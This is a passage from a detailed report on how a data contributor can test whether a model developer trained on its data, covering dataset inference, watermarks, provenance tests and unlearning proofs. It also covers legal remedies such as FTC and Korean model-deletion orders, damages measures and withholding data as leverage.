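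Anyone testing a list of suspect documents needs to correct for the number tested. Suppose C tests 100 reports and wants no more than 10% of those it names to be false accusations on average. To name just one report, it needs a p-value of 0.001 or lower, which requires at least 999 reserved reports. If ten reports have equally low p-values, 0.01 is low enough to name all ten.

These guarantees hold only if the reserved documents and the unused documents under test are interchangeable. If they differ slightly, Niu and colleagues add the size of the difference to the error rate, so a difference of 0.02 could raise a 1% error rate to 3%. Their method also requires separate unused documents to train the test, set its scale and calculate the final p-values, as well as some documents that the developer is known to have used. Testing for further training requires access to the version of the model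 from before that training began.

C can meet the main condition by choosing the reserved records at random before it sends anything. Few data owners do this, according to *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025), and once an owner discloses its reserved records, someone can train on those too. The paper proposes generating artificial comparison records instead, but a random reserve is safer because, as the paper acknowledges, artificial records may differ from real ones.

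Most of these methods need the probability that the model gives each token, which many online services don't reveal. *Hey, That's My Data!* (2025) describes an alternative that uses only text. The tester trains the suspect model further on part of the disputed data and measures how much its answers change. They change more if the model was originally trained on that data than if the data is new to it. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) instead checks which of two sets of reference models gives answers more like the suspect model's. Both methods are useful for deciding whether to demand an audit, but C would have a stronger case if the contract gave an auditor access to the probabilities.

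### Watermarked text

A watermark spreads a faint random signal through a whole text instead of putting it in one string. *STAMP Your Content* (Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi, 2025) uses a language model to write several versions of each document, with a different secret key slightly favouring certain words in each version. The owner releases one version and keeps the others private. If a suspect model predicts the released versions better than the private ones across many documents, the model was probably trained on the released versions.

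They tested the method on a model with 1 billion weights by adding the questions from four public tests to its training text. Each set of questions appeared once and made up less than 0.001% of the text. The p-values ranged from 0.0007 to 0.0000066. On a model that had not seen the questions, they were between 0.31 and 0.54, as expected.

All versions must come from the same process, because language models tend to favor text written by other language models. Comparing C's original reports with machine-written versions would therefore be unsound. Rewriting is also risky for medical reports, because a changed word could alter the meaning. A drug company could use the method more safely on background documents than on results.

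### Recognising a derived or distilled model

Sometimes C suspects that another company's model comes from the shared model. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that uses the order of the training data. Models retain examples from late in training slightly better than earlier ones. If a suspect model shows this pattern across thousands of the shared model's training examples, it very likely comes from that training run. The developer shuffled the examples at random, so an unrelated model would match their order only by chance.

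The test still worked after further training. It was run on more than 40 models that others had made by further training public models with 1 to 12 billion weights, and the p-value was at most about one in 100 million for all but six. The tester needs the original training order and the suspect model's token probabilities, or estimates of them. A would normally hold the training order, so C should ask for a sealed copy.

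Kuditipudi and colleagues can also test text alone. They need several hundred thousand tokens, but a few hundred can be enough if they repeat the last part of the original model's training on reshuffled data for comparison.

An auditor with both models' weights can compare them directly. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) describes tests that give p-values for whether two models were trained independently. But the tests don't show whether one model came from the other or both came from a third model. If A's insurance model and the shared detector started from the same public model, a positive result would not show that A had used the detector.

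Other methods compare models' answers. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) checks whether two models agree more often than unrelated models do. *Stemma* (2026) reduces answers to a limited set of choices, because differences in wording and later training can obscure the resemblance. *TokenPrint* (2026) compares the words that models favour internally on 250 factual questions, but cautions that evidence from outputs can't reliably establish a model's exact origin. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that models trained independently on similar data can resemble each other more than a model resembles its own descendant. Hospitals that train on similar scans should expect the same problem.

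Distilled models are the hardest to identify, because similar answers might come from distillation or just from similar training data. If A's language model watermarks its answers, a model trained on them can pick up the watermark. Zhang and colleagues report that testers can detect this with high confidence even when only 5% of the training text is watermarked. This helps A and C against customers who copy the model, but it doesn't help C against A, because A can turn the watermark off. Further training can also destroy a watermark that the developer built into the weights.

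### Why weights cannot prove removal

The outside tests can show that removal failed. If C's marker ranked first in the old detector and still ranks first in the new one, C has reason to ask A for an explanation. If the marker drops to 412th place, C has some evidence that removal worked, but A may only have hidden the model's memorization of that string.

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that even full access to the weights can't prove that data was removed. A training step averages the slopes from several records, and different records can have the same average. Suppose the slopes for one weight are 0.6 from C's record and 0.2 from B's, which average 0.4. Two of D's records, with slopes of 0.3 and 0.5, would change the weight by the same amount. A could therefore train on C's and B's records but log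 D's two instead.

Thudi and colleagues call this forging and showed that it works on standard models and datasets, within a small margin of error. The same weights can therefore come from training with C's record or without it. They conclude that A can prove only that it followed a suitable removal procedure, and that an auditor must check both the procedure and how A carried it out.

Forging would be harder for all of a member's data than for a single record. If A trains on random groups of 50 records and 15% of the records come from C, only about 0.03% of the groups contain nothing from C, so A would have to find convincing substitutes for nearly every step. C should still not rely on this, because the members' scans may be very similar.

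*Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) proposes a statistical test of a model's outputs, because auditors generally can't check whether the model matches one retrained without the data. It shows that a model that passes both this test and a check that it is still useful has approximately unlearned the data. That could be enough for a patient who wants to be sure that the model reveals nothing about them, but a contributor whose contract requires retraining also needs evidence that the retraining took place.

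### Proofs that the owner can supply

The simplest proof is a detailed training log. In proof of learning, a method Thudi and colleagues describe, A regularly saves the weights and records the data and settings for each step. An auditor repeats some of the steps and checks that the results match, allowing for small differences between computers. This makes it hard to fake a training run, but an auditor who sees the log only afterwards could miss forged steps. A should therefore deposit a fingerprint of the dataset before retraining, and use a random process it doesn't control to order the records.

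A zero-knowledge proof lets A show that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the data or the weights. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *zkUnlearner*, apply this to retraining:

1. A publishes a commitment to the dataset, a short code that fixes the records without revealing them.
2. Each record has a hidden switch. When C leaves, A turns off the switches for C's records, which cancels their effect on training.
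3. A retrains the model and produces a proof that every step followed the rules and used the committed data.
4. C checks the proof without seeing the other members' records.

The system also uses verifiable randomness to stop A from choosing convenient groups of records. Another check looks for records that would change the model in almost the same way as a removed one. How to handle these records is an open problem, because they may belong to a member that wants to stay.

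The tests so far are tiny. For a neural network with four inputs, four hidden units and four outputs, proving one training step on 50 records took 0.94 seconds on an ordinary computer. The proof was 192 bytes long, and checking it took 0.2 seconds. Proving time grows with the number of steps, so at this rate one pass through the remaining 850,000 records would take 17,000 steps and nearly four and a half hours, even for a network far too small to read a scan. For now, C would do better to ask for retraining in an enclave or in front of an auditor.

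In federated learning, B, D and E would also have to supply proofs. No proof about the retrained detector shows that A has deleted the old detector or isn't training another model on C's scans elsewhere.

### Access and error rates

The law rarely sets a numerical standard for this kind of evidence, so the members can agree on one in advance. A p-value below 5% might entitle C to an audit. A limit of 1 in 1,000, after correcting for repeated tests, would be more reasonable for a claim that could lead to damages or deletion. The p-value is not the probability that A is innocent, which also depends on the other evidence.

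| Test or proof | Access needed | Error rate in a dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Membership test on one record | Token probabilities and good reference models | Usually impossible to establish for a large commercial model |
| Planted marker | The model's loss on every string in the list | 1 in 1,000 if the planted string ranks first among 1,000, times the number of models tested |
| Dataset inference | Token probabilities and randomly reserved records | Below 1 in 1,000 with enough records, if they are truly comparable |
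| Watermarked versions | Token probabilities and the private versions | About 1 in 1,400 to 1 in 150,000 in Rastogi and colleagues' tests |
| Repeated passages | The model's answers | Very low for long, distinctive passages, but hard to calculate |
| Training-order test | Token probabilities and the original training order | 1 in 100 million or lower in most of Kuditipudi and colleagues' tests |
| Similarity of answers | The model's answers | Unreliable if the models had similar training data |
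| Training log | The log, the data and computers to repeat the steps | No fixed rate; depends on when and how the auditor checks |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The proof and the commitments | Negligible for the calculation itself; covers nothing outside it |

### What to prepare before joining

C should add a marker to its data and choose a random reserve of records before the first transfer or training round, because it can't do either with records A already has.

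C should plant several independent markers, each in a number of records, because a marker that appears only once may leave too faint a trace. Testing for a marker can reveal it to whoever runs the model, so C should leave some untested for later disputes. If C sends copies to more than one recipient, it can put a different marker in each to find out which copy someone trained on.

C should record how it generated the strings, how it made the random draw and which records contain each marker. A trustee should hold this in a dated, sealed file, so that A can't claim C picked the winning string after seeing the results. C should also keep fingerprints of every file it delivers. The contract should require A to deposit the training order and the starting weights, and to give an auditor token probabilities (or the equivalent scores for an image model) for any Covered Model.

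C should reserve at least 1,000 comparable records for the final calculation, and more to set up the test. C should choose them by patient instead of by scan, because a model trained on one scan of a patient may perform better on that patient's other scans. The records should cover the same years, departments and machines as the contributed data. C must keep them out of every other AI project and publication, since a single leak could make them useless for comparison. If C is a hospital with 150,000 scans, reserving 3,000 would withhold 2% of its contribution from the shared model.

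## Acting on a breach: deletion orders, damages and withholding data

Suppose C finds its planted marker in A's new insurance model, and the statistical evidence is strong enough for an accusation. C should secure the evidence first, then get A's records, then ask a court to stop the damage from growing, and only then choose a final remedy. If C has A delete everything immediately, A will also destroy the logs, old weights and copies of the data that show what it did.

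### Preserving evidence and getting records

C can start by sending A a written notice to keep its training logs, saved weights, computing bills and messages about the insurance model. The notice should also tell A to pause any deletion that the retention clause would soon require. In the United States, a company that expects a lawsuit must keep relevant evidence, and a court can penalise it for destroying any.

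Courts can also order a party to preserve data. In the New York Times's copyright lawsuit against OpenAI, a judge ordered OpenAI in May 2025 to keep ChatGPT logs that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI objected that this overrode its users' privacy choices. The duty to keep new logs ended that September. A could raise the same privacy objection to keeping patients' scans. A sealed copy held by a trustee would preserve the evidence without leaving the scans in A's hands.

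An independent expert should run C's own tests and record the date, the model version, every input and every answer. C should finish this before accusing A, because A could respond by changing the model or blocking C's access.

An audit clause is the quickest way to get A's records. Without one, C's options depend on the country. An English court can order disclosure before a lawsuit begins if this is likely to help settle the dispute or save costs. It can also order disclosure from an outsider caught up in the wrongdoing, such as a cloud company that rented computers to A. In the US, C usually has to sue first, and its complaint must contain enough facts to make the accusation plausible.

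### Interim orders

A lawsuit can take years, and A could meanwhile sell the insurance model or train others from it. C can ask the court for an interim order preventing this until judgment. A US court considers whether C is likely to win, whether C would otherwise suffer harm that money can't repair, how the order would affect each side, and the public interest. An English court asks whether C has a serious case, whether damages would be enough, and which side would suffer more from a wrong decision.

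In England, C normally also has to promise to compensate A if C loses at trial. If the order held back a product that earns €100,000 a month and the case took 18 months, C could owe €1.8 million.

Courts have granted narrow requests more readily than requests to stop training altogether, although there are few cases. In 2017 Waymo accused Uber of benefiting from about 14,000 confidential files that an engineer had taken. The judge ordered Uber to return the files, keep the engineer away from work on laser sensors and report who had seen the material, but let Uber's self-driving programme continue. In March 2025 a US judge refused to stop Anthropic from training on music publishers' lyrics, because the request was too broad and the publishers had not shown irreparable harm. Two months later a court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training on public Facebook and Instagram posts. C might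 therefore ask only that A keep the insurance model's weights in-house and not train from them before the trial.

### Who can grant each remedy

| Remedy | Who can grant it | What C or the authority must show | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim ban | A court, and in some cases a regulator | An urgent need and a credible case | Rare against AI training |
| Model deletion by a regulator | A consumer or data protection authority | A breach of the law that the authority enforces | At least ten US orders by January 2025, and one in South Korea that month |
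| Model deletion by a court | A court with power to order destruction | A violation, and usually that money is not enough | No US ruling on the remedy by 2025 |
| Damages | A court or arbitrator | A breach and the loss it caused | Common in general, but with few precedents for a small share of a model's training |
| Surrender of profits | A court | A wrongful gain that comes from C's data | Well established for trade secrets, exceptional for breach of contract in England |
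| Agreed remedy, such as a freeze or fixed penalty | A court or arbitrator, if A refuses to comply | A breach of the clause | Depends on the contract |

### Deletion orders by the US Federal Trade Commission

In 2019, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, began ordering companies to delete models as well as data. The first order was against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had collected Facebook users' data by deception. *The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) lists ten such orders up to January 2025. They typically cover any model developed "in whole or in part" from the data.

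Everalbum ran a photo storage app and trained face recognition on its users' pictures. In 2021 the FTC required it to delete the photos and videos of people who had deactivated their accounts, as well as the models it had developed from users' uploads.

In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo settled a case about a weight-loss app that collected children's data without their parents' permission. They had to pay $1.5 million, delete the data and destroy any algorithms derived from it, according to the FTC. There may have been no such algorithms, because, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022), a law firm's commentary, points out, the government never alleged that Kurbo had trained any on the data.

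Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters. Its 2023 settlement with the FTC required it to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them, and to direct third parties to do the same. Those third parties had not signed the settlement, so C can't assume that a similar order against A would bind a company that already has A's weights.

Even in those years the FTC sometimes didn't order companies to delete their models. In 2023 it accused Amazon of unlawfully keeping children's voice recordings from its Alexa devices. As Wilf-Townsend notes, the order barred Amazon from using deleted recordings to create or improve models, but let it keep the models it had already trained.

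Nearly all the companies agreed to these terms in settlements, so judges did not have to decide whether the FTC could impose them on an unwilling defendant. C can't sue under the FTC Act. It can report A to the FTC, but the FTC can act only if A violated the Act, for example by deceiving patients about the use of their data. Breaking a promise to another member may not be enough.

### OkCupid, Clarifai and the FTC's change of course

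In 2014 the founder of Clarifai, a face recognition company, asked the dating site OkCupid for data. OkCupid's founders had invested in Clarifai. According to the FTC, OkCupid handed over nearly three million users' photos, along with location and other data, and set no formal or contractual limits on their use. The agency alleged that this broke OkCupid's privacy policy and that the company and its owner, Match, then tried to conceal it. The FTC had to go to court to make OkCupid answer its demand for information.

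The settlement of 30 March 2026 bars OkCupid and Match from misrepresenting how they handle personal data, but imposes no fine and requires no deletion. Clarifai, which the FTC did not accuse of wrongdoing, nevertheless deleted the photos and the models it had trained on them. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* reports that Clarifai certified the deletion to the FTC on 7 April and told a congresswoman's office about the models nine days later. Clarifai also said that it had not shared the data with third parties. It didn't say how long it had used the models, and it is unknown whether models derived from them survive elsewhere.

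The users whose photos were shared therefore got a better result than the order required, but it took 12 years, and the only evidence of it is Clarifai's own statement. A contributor in OkCupid's position would have little to enforce, because OkCupid had set no limits on what Clarifai could do with the photos.

On the day of the settlement, FTC commissioner Mark Meador said that people view deleting data and algorithms as "the more extreme measures", although all options remained available. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) also reports that the FTC's $10 million settlement with Disney over children's privacy did not require deletion either. In December 2025, the agency had already set aside an order that banned the company Rytr from offering an AI tool that wrote reviews, according to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr order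 for burdening AI innovation*. The order did not require Rytr to delete a model, but setting it aside also suggests that the FTC is moving away from strict remedies. C should not rely on help from the FTC.

### South Korea and Europe

South Korea's privacy regulator went further in a case where customer data was used for a new purpose. The payment company Kakao Pay sent the data to Alipay, which used it to build a model that scored how likely each customer was to have too little money for purchases in Apple's App Store. PIPC (2025), the regulator's announcement, says Kakao Pay sent data on all its users, although fewer than 20% of those who had registered it as a payment method used Apple's system. The regulator fined Kakao Pay about 6 billion won ($4.2 million) and ordered Alipay to destroy the model.

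Kakao Pay challenged its sanctions and lost in June 2026. *Customer Data Leaked from Alipay* (Sung, 2026) reports that the Seoul Administrative Court held that customers had agreed to identity checks and billing, but not to the scoring. The ruling concerned Kakao Pay, so it did not test the deletion order against Alipay. It is unclear whether Alipay has destroyed the model. The case is a warning to contributors because Kakao Pay, which supplied the data, paid the larger fine, while Alipay, which built the model, paid none.

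Under the GDPR, European authorities can ban processing, order erasure and impose fines. The EDPB's 2024 opinion on AI models says these authorities may order a developer to erase unlawfully processed data or, if that isn't possible and the measure is proportionate, the whole dataset "and/or the AI model itself". NALSAR Tech Law Forum, an Indian law school's blog, points out that the GDPR's right to erasure was not designed for machine learning, which leaves open whether erasure is feasible and proportionate.

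By 2025, European data protection authorities had mostly acted against data rather than models, according to an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles*. In August 2024, for example, Ireland's authority went to court over X's use of Europeans' public posts to train its chatbot, Grok. X agreed to stop using posts it had collected over about three months, but did not have to destroy Grok. A data protection authority is therefore more likely to help C stop further training than to remove an existing model.

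### Asking a court to destroy a model

Private claimants have begun to ask for deletion too. The New York Times wants OpenAI to destroy models trained on its articles, relying on a section of the US Copyright Act that lets courts order the destruction of objects used to make unlawful copies. The EU's trade secrets directive gives courts a similar power over infringing goods, which would cover model weights only if they count as goods.

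Even a very large settlement can leave a model untouched. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book, for downloading pirated copies. It also agreed to destroy the pirated files, but not its models. The judge had already ruled that training on books was fair use, so the authors had a much stronger claim over the copies than over the models.

### Measuring C's loss

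Damages for breach of contract should put C in the position it would have been in if A had kept its promise. The amount is difficult to work out when C has lost no sales. C still has its scans, and A's insurance model does not compete with a hospital.

One answer is to estimate the fee that A would have paid for permission. In *One Step v Morris-Garner* (2018), the UK Supreme Court accepted that such a fee can be the right measure when someone breaches a right to control confidential information, but refused to apply that measure to an ordinary promise not to compete. English courts order a party to surrender its profits from a breach of contract only in exceptional cases, such as that of George Blake, a former spy who published his memoirs.

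Trade secret law offers more. In the US, C can claim its own loss plus any further gain by A, or a reasonable royalty instead. A court can add up to twice the damages if A acted wilfully and maliciously. But US appeals courts disagree about whether damages can include the research costs that a wrongdoer avoided. In 2020 one upheld a $140 million award on this basis against Tata Consultancy Services, which had taken confidential documents from the medical software company Epic. In 2023 another overturned a $285 million award against the software company Syntel, partly because the owner's secrets had kept their value. A could cite the second decision and argue that C's scans have also kept their value.

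A claim for unjust enrichment requires C to show that A gained at C's expense without a legal justification. Courts often reject such a claim if a valid contract covers the subject. The claim is more useful when the contract is void or A was never a party to it, for instance if A is a buyer that received the weights from D.

Suppose the insurance model has earned A €2 million in profit, and 150,000 of the million training records came from C. With invented but plausible prices, the usual measures give very different results:

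| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable licence fee | 150,000 scans × €1 | €150,000 |
| Cost that A avoided | 150,000 scans × €5 to obtain and label | €750,000 |
| Share of profit by records | 15% × €2 million | €300,000 |
| Profit that depended on C | €2 million − €1.96 million without C's data | €40,000 |

The third measure is too generous because it treats data as the only source of profit and ignores A's engineers and computers. The fourth measures the effect of C's data more directly, and an expert can estimate it by training a model without that data. But it can undervalue data that several members could have supplied. If C and D have similar scans, removing either set may not reduce A's profit, while removing both reduces it by €400,000. The measure could then value each set at zero. A fairer method averages what each member's data adds over every order in which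 the members might have joined. Whichever of C and D joins first adds €400,000 and the other adds nothing, so each set is worth €200,000 on average.

C does not need an exact figure. Wilf-Townsend notes that US courts accept a reasonable approximation of wrongful gains. He adds that a large share can be easy to rule out. For example, nobody can say precisely how much of GPT-4's value would come from a single John Irving novel, but it is clearly not a significant fraction. C should expect the same argument if A mixed C's scans with billions of other images. A penalty agreed in advance avoids much of this dispute.

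### Why the claim in Dinerstein v. Google failed

Patients who object to a new use of their records can find it even harder to prove a loss. Matt Dinerstein stayed at the University of Chicago's hospital twice in 2015. The university gave Google several years of de-identified patient records in return for a licence to use the resulting predictive models. Their agreement prohibited any attempt to identify patients.

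Dinerstein sued in 2019 for breach of contract, invasion of privacy and unjust enrichment, among other claims. He argued that Google could identify him by combining the dates in his records with location data from his phone, that he had paid the hospital partly for confidentiality, and that it owed him a royalty for the use of his records. The trial court dismissed the case in 2020, finding no plausible financial loss from the alleged breach of contract.

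The appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2023 because Dinerstein had not shown a concrete injury, which a claimant in a US federal court must do before the court can rule on the claim itself. It held that a broken promise alone is not enough. Dinerstein had not alleged that Google had tried to identify him, so the risk that it would was too speculative. Nor had he shown that the transfer had cost him money or made his records less valuable to him. The court therefore did not decide whether the sharing was lawful.

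A hospital or drug company is in a better position if it can show a lost licence fee, a lost customer or the cost of responding to the breach. C should therefore keep price lists, earlier licences and any offers for its data. It may also prefer a state court or arbitration, where the federal rule on injury does not apply.

### The case for and against deleting a shared model

If the worst outcome for A is paying the €150,000 it should have paid at the start, A has little reason to ask first. With a one-in-three chance of getting caught, the expected cost of cheating is only €50,000. Deletion removes the incentive to cheat and ends harm that money can't undo, such as a model leaking patients' records.

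Wilf-Townsend objects that the FTC's wording amounts to a "no bad bytes" rule, under which even a tiny amount of unlawful data requires deleting an entire model. Courts normally make a wrongdoer surrender only the profits that the wrong caused. He compares the problem to a building that extends slightly onto a neighbour's land. Courts usually let the building stand and award money if the intrusion is small, removal would be expensive and the builder didn't know about it. He wants courts to consider how much of a model's value came from the unlawful data, how culpable the developer was, the hardship to each side, and the effect on others, including patients who benefit from a medical model.

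These factors favour different outcomes for A's two models. B, D and E supplied 45% of the tumour detector's training records, and deleting the detector would hurt them and their patients more than it would hurt A. The insurance model serves only A, which trained it knowing that the agreement forbade this. C therefore has a strong case for deleting that model, even if C's scans were a small part of the training data.

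A deletion order can also become a bargaining tool. If A values the insurance model at €2 million and C would have licensed its scans for €150,000, A might pay C ten times that fee not to enforce the order. Wilf-Townsend finds such a payment reasonable when most of the model's value came from the claimant's data, but a demand from C, which supplied 15% of the records, would look more like a ransom.

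For the shared detector, a court or the members themselves could choose something less drastic:

- **Payment.** A pays for the past use and a continuing royalty. The EU's trade secrets directive allows payment instead of an injunction if the user did not know about the violation, the injunction would cause disproportionate harm and money would reasonably satisfy the owner.
- **Limits on use.** A keeps the detector for diagnosis but may not train it further, sell it or use it in insurance. An auditor checks compliance.
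- **Partial removal.** A retrains the detector without C's scans by a fixed date, and the members use the old version until then.

Removing the data later does not excuse the original breach. Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that unlearning and output filters can't make unlawful copying and training lawful after the fact, because compliance depends on where the data came from. Their argument is convincing for past liability, since whoever trained on the data has already benefited from it. But a court can consider the removal when it decides whether deletion is necessary to prevent future harm.

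### Using future data as leverage

C can sometimes put pressure on A without going to court, by refusing to send new data. Suppose a fraud detector earns A €1 million a year with C's updates and €850,000 without them. To avoid losing that €150,000, A would give up an unauthorised credit model that earns €100,000 a year, but not one that earns €400,000. If B and D also stopped sending data, the detector might become unusable and A would have to give way. A coordinated refusal by competing banks could breach competition law, so they should take legal advice first.

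C also has to check that it is free to stop supplying data. If the agreement requires C to supply data, withholding it could put C in breach, unless A's own breach is serious enough to release C or the contract allows suspension.

GPs in England tried this kind of pressure in 2026, a year after they had objected to the Foresight model. The dispute was about their national contract for 2026/27, not AI. The government had imposed the contract although 99% of the almost 17,000 GPs who voted had rejected it. From 1 May, the British Medical Association (BMA) urged practices to stop honouring voluntary agreements to share patient data for purposes other than direct care, such as research and planning.

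*BMA urges GPs to withhold patient data* (Tonkin, 2026) reports that withholding data was meant to show the government how much it relies on GP data, including for its planned single care record. The BMA's *GPs in England say progress made, but Government offer insufficient* (2026) told practices to sign no new voluntary agreements and to review existing ones. It stressed that the action was lawful and would not require anyone to breach the contract.

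Practices first had to find out what they had agreed to. The BMA's template letter said it had been "a challenge" to get an up-to-date register of the agreements, and asked local health boards for a full list with the purpose and legal basis of each. It also gave notice that the practice intended to end agreements it had no contractual duty to keep, Pulse reported. A contributor that already has a record of where its data goes could act much faster.

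The immediate effect seems to have been small. Pulse reported that the health department called the action a "data audit" with "no impact on patient services". A commentary in Pulse described it as a vague threat to leave some agreements and "a bit tame". Pulse also reported that the BMA presented the letter as the first step in a sequence that would let it "up the ante" a month later. Further monthly actions followed, including limits on taking over unfunded care from hospitals, according to the BMA's *GP collective action*.

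The BMA paused the escalation in September while it sought written confirmation of new formal talks. On 4 December it announced that it was entering formal talks with the government, but complained that there was still no firm commitment to enough resources (*Campaigning on the future of General Practice*, 2026). The data action may have helped, but it was one of several measures, and it is unclear how many practices stopped sharing. The government also kept all the data it already had when GPs refused to share more.

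### Disputes between states

In 2015 the US Supreme Court ordered Nebraska to pay Kansas $3.7 million for taking more water from a shared river than the two states had agreed. Nebraska also had to pay Kansas $1.8 million of its gains because it had knowingly risked breaking the agreement. Wilf-Townsend cites the case as an example of a remedy that exceeds the claimant's loss in order to deter future violations.

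Sovereign states rarely have such a court. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if both sides have accepted its jurisdiction, and immunity often protects a state from lawsuits in another country's courts. A treaty can provide for arbitration, but a declaration of intent like the UK's with Ukraine usually does not. Classified training records would make a breach even harder to prove.

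Withholding data is therefore the most practical sanction. A state that shares data voluntarily can stop, and one that shares it under a treaty can suspend its own duties in response to a material breach. International law also allows countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts meant to make the other state comply. They must be proportionate, and the injured state normally has to demand compliance and offer negotiations first.

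A state may also stop sharing because it objects to how an ally uses the information. CNN reported in November 2025 that Britain had stopped giving the US some intelligence about suspected drug-smuggling boats in the Caribbean, because it considered US strikes on such boats unlawful. The US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, called the report false. In a similar dispute over a shared military model, the ally could keep using what the model had already learned after the contributor stopped sharing data.

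Ukraine could exclude a partner from Avengers Labs, and the partner's models would then become less useful as Russian drones and tactics changed. But allies can also withhold help from Ukraine, as the US did in March 2025 when it stopped sharing intelligence for about a week to push Ukraine towards peace talks. Ukraine would have to weigh the harm from an ally's unauthorised training against the weapons and intelligence that the ally provides.
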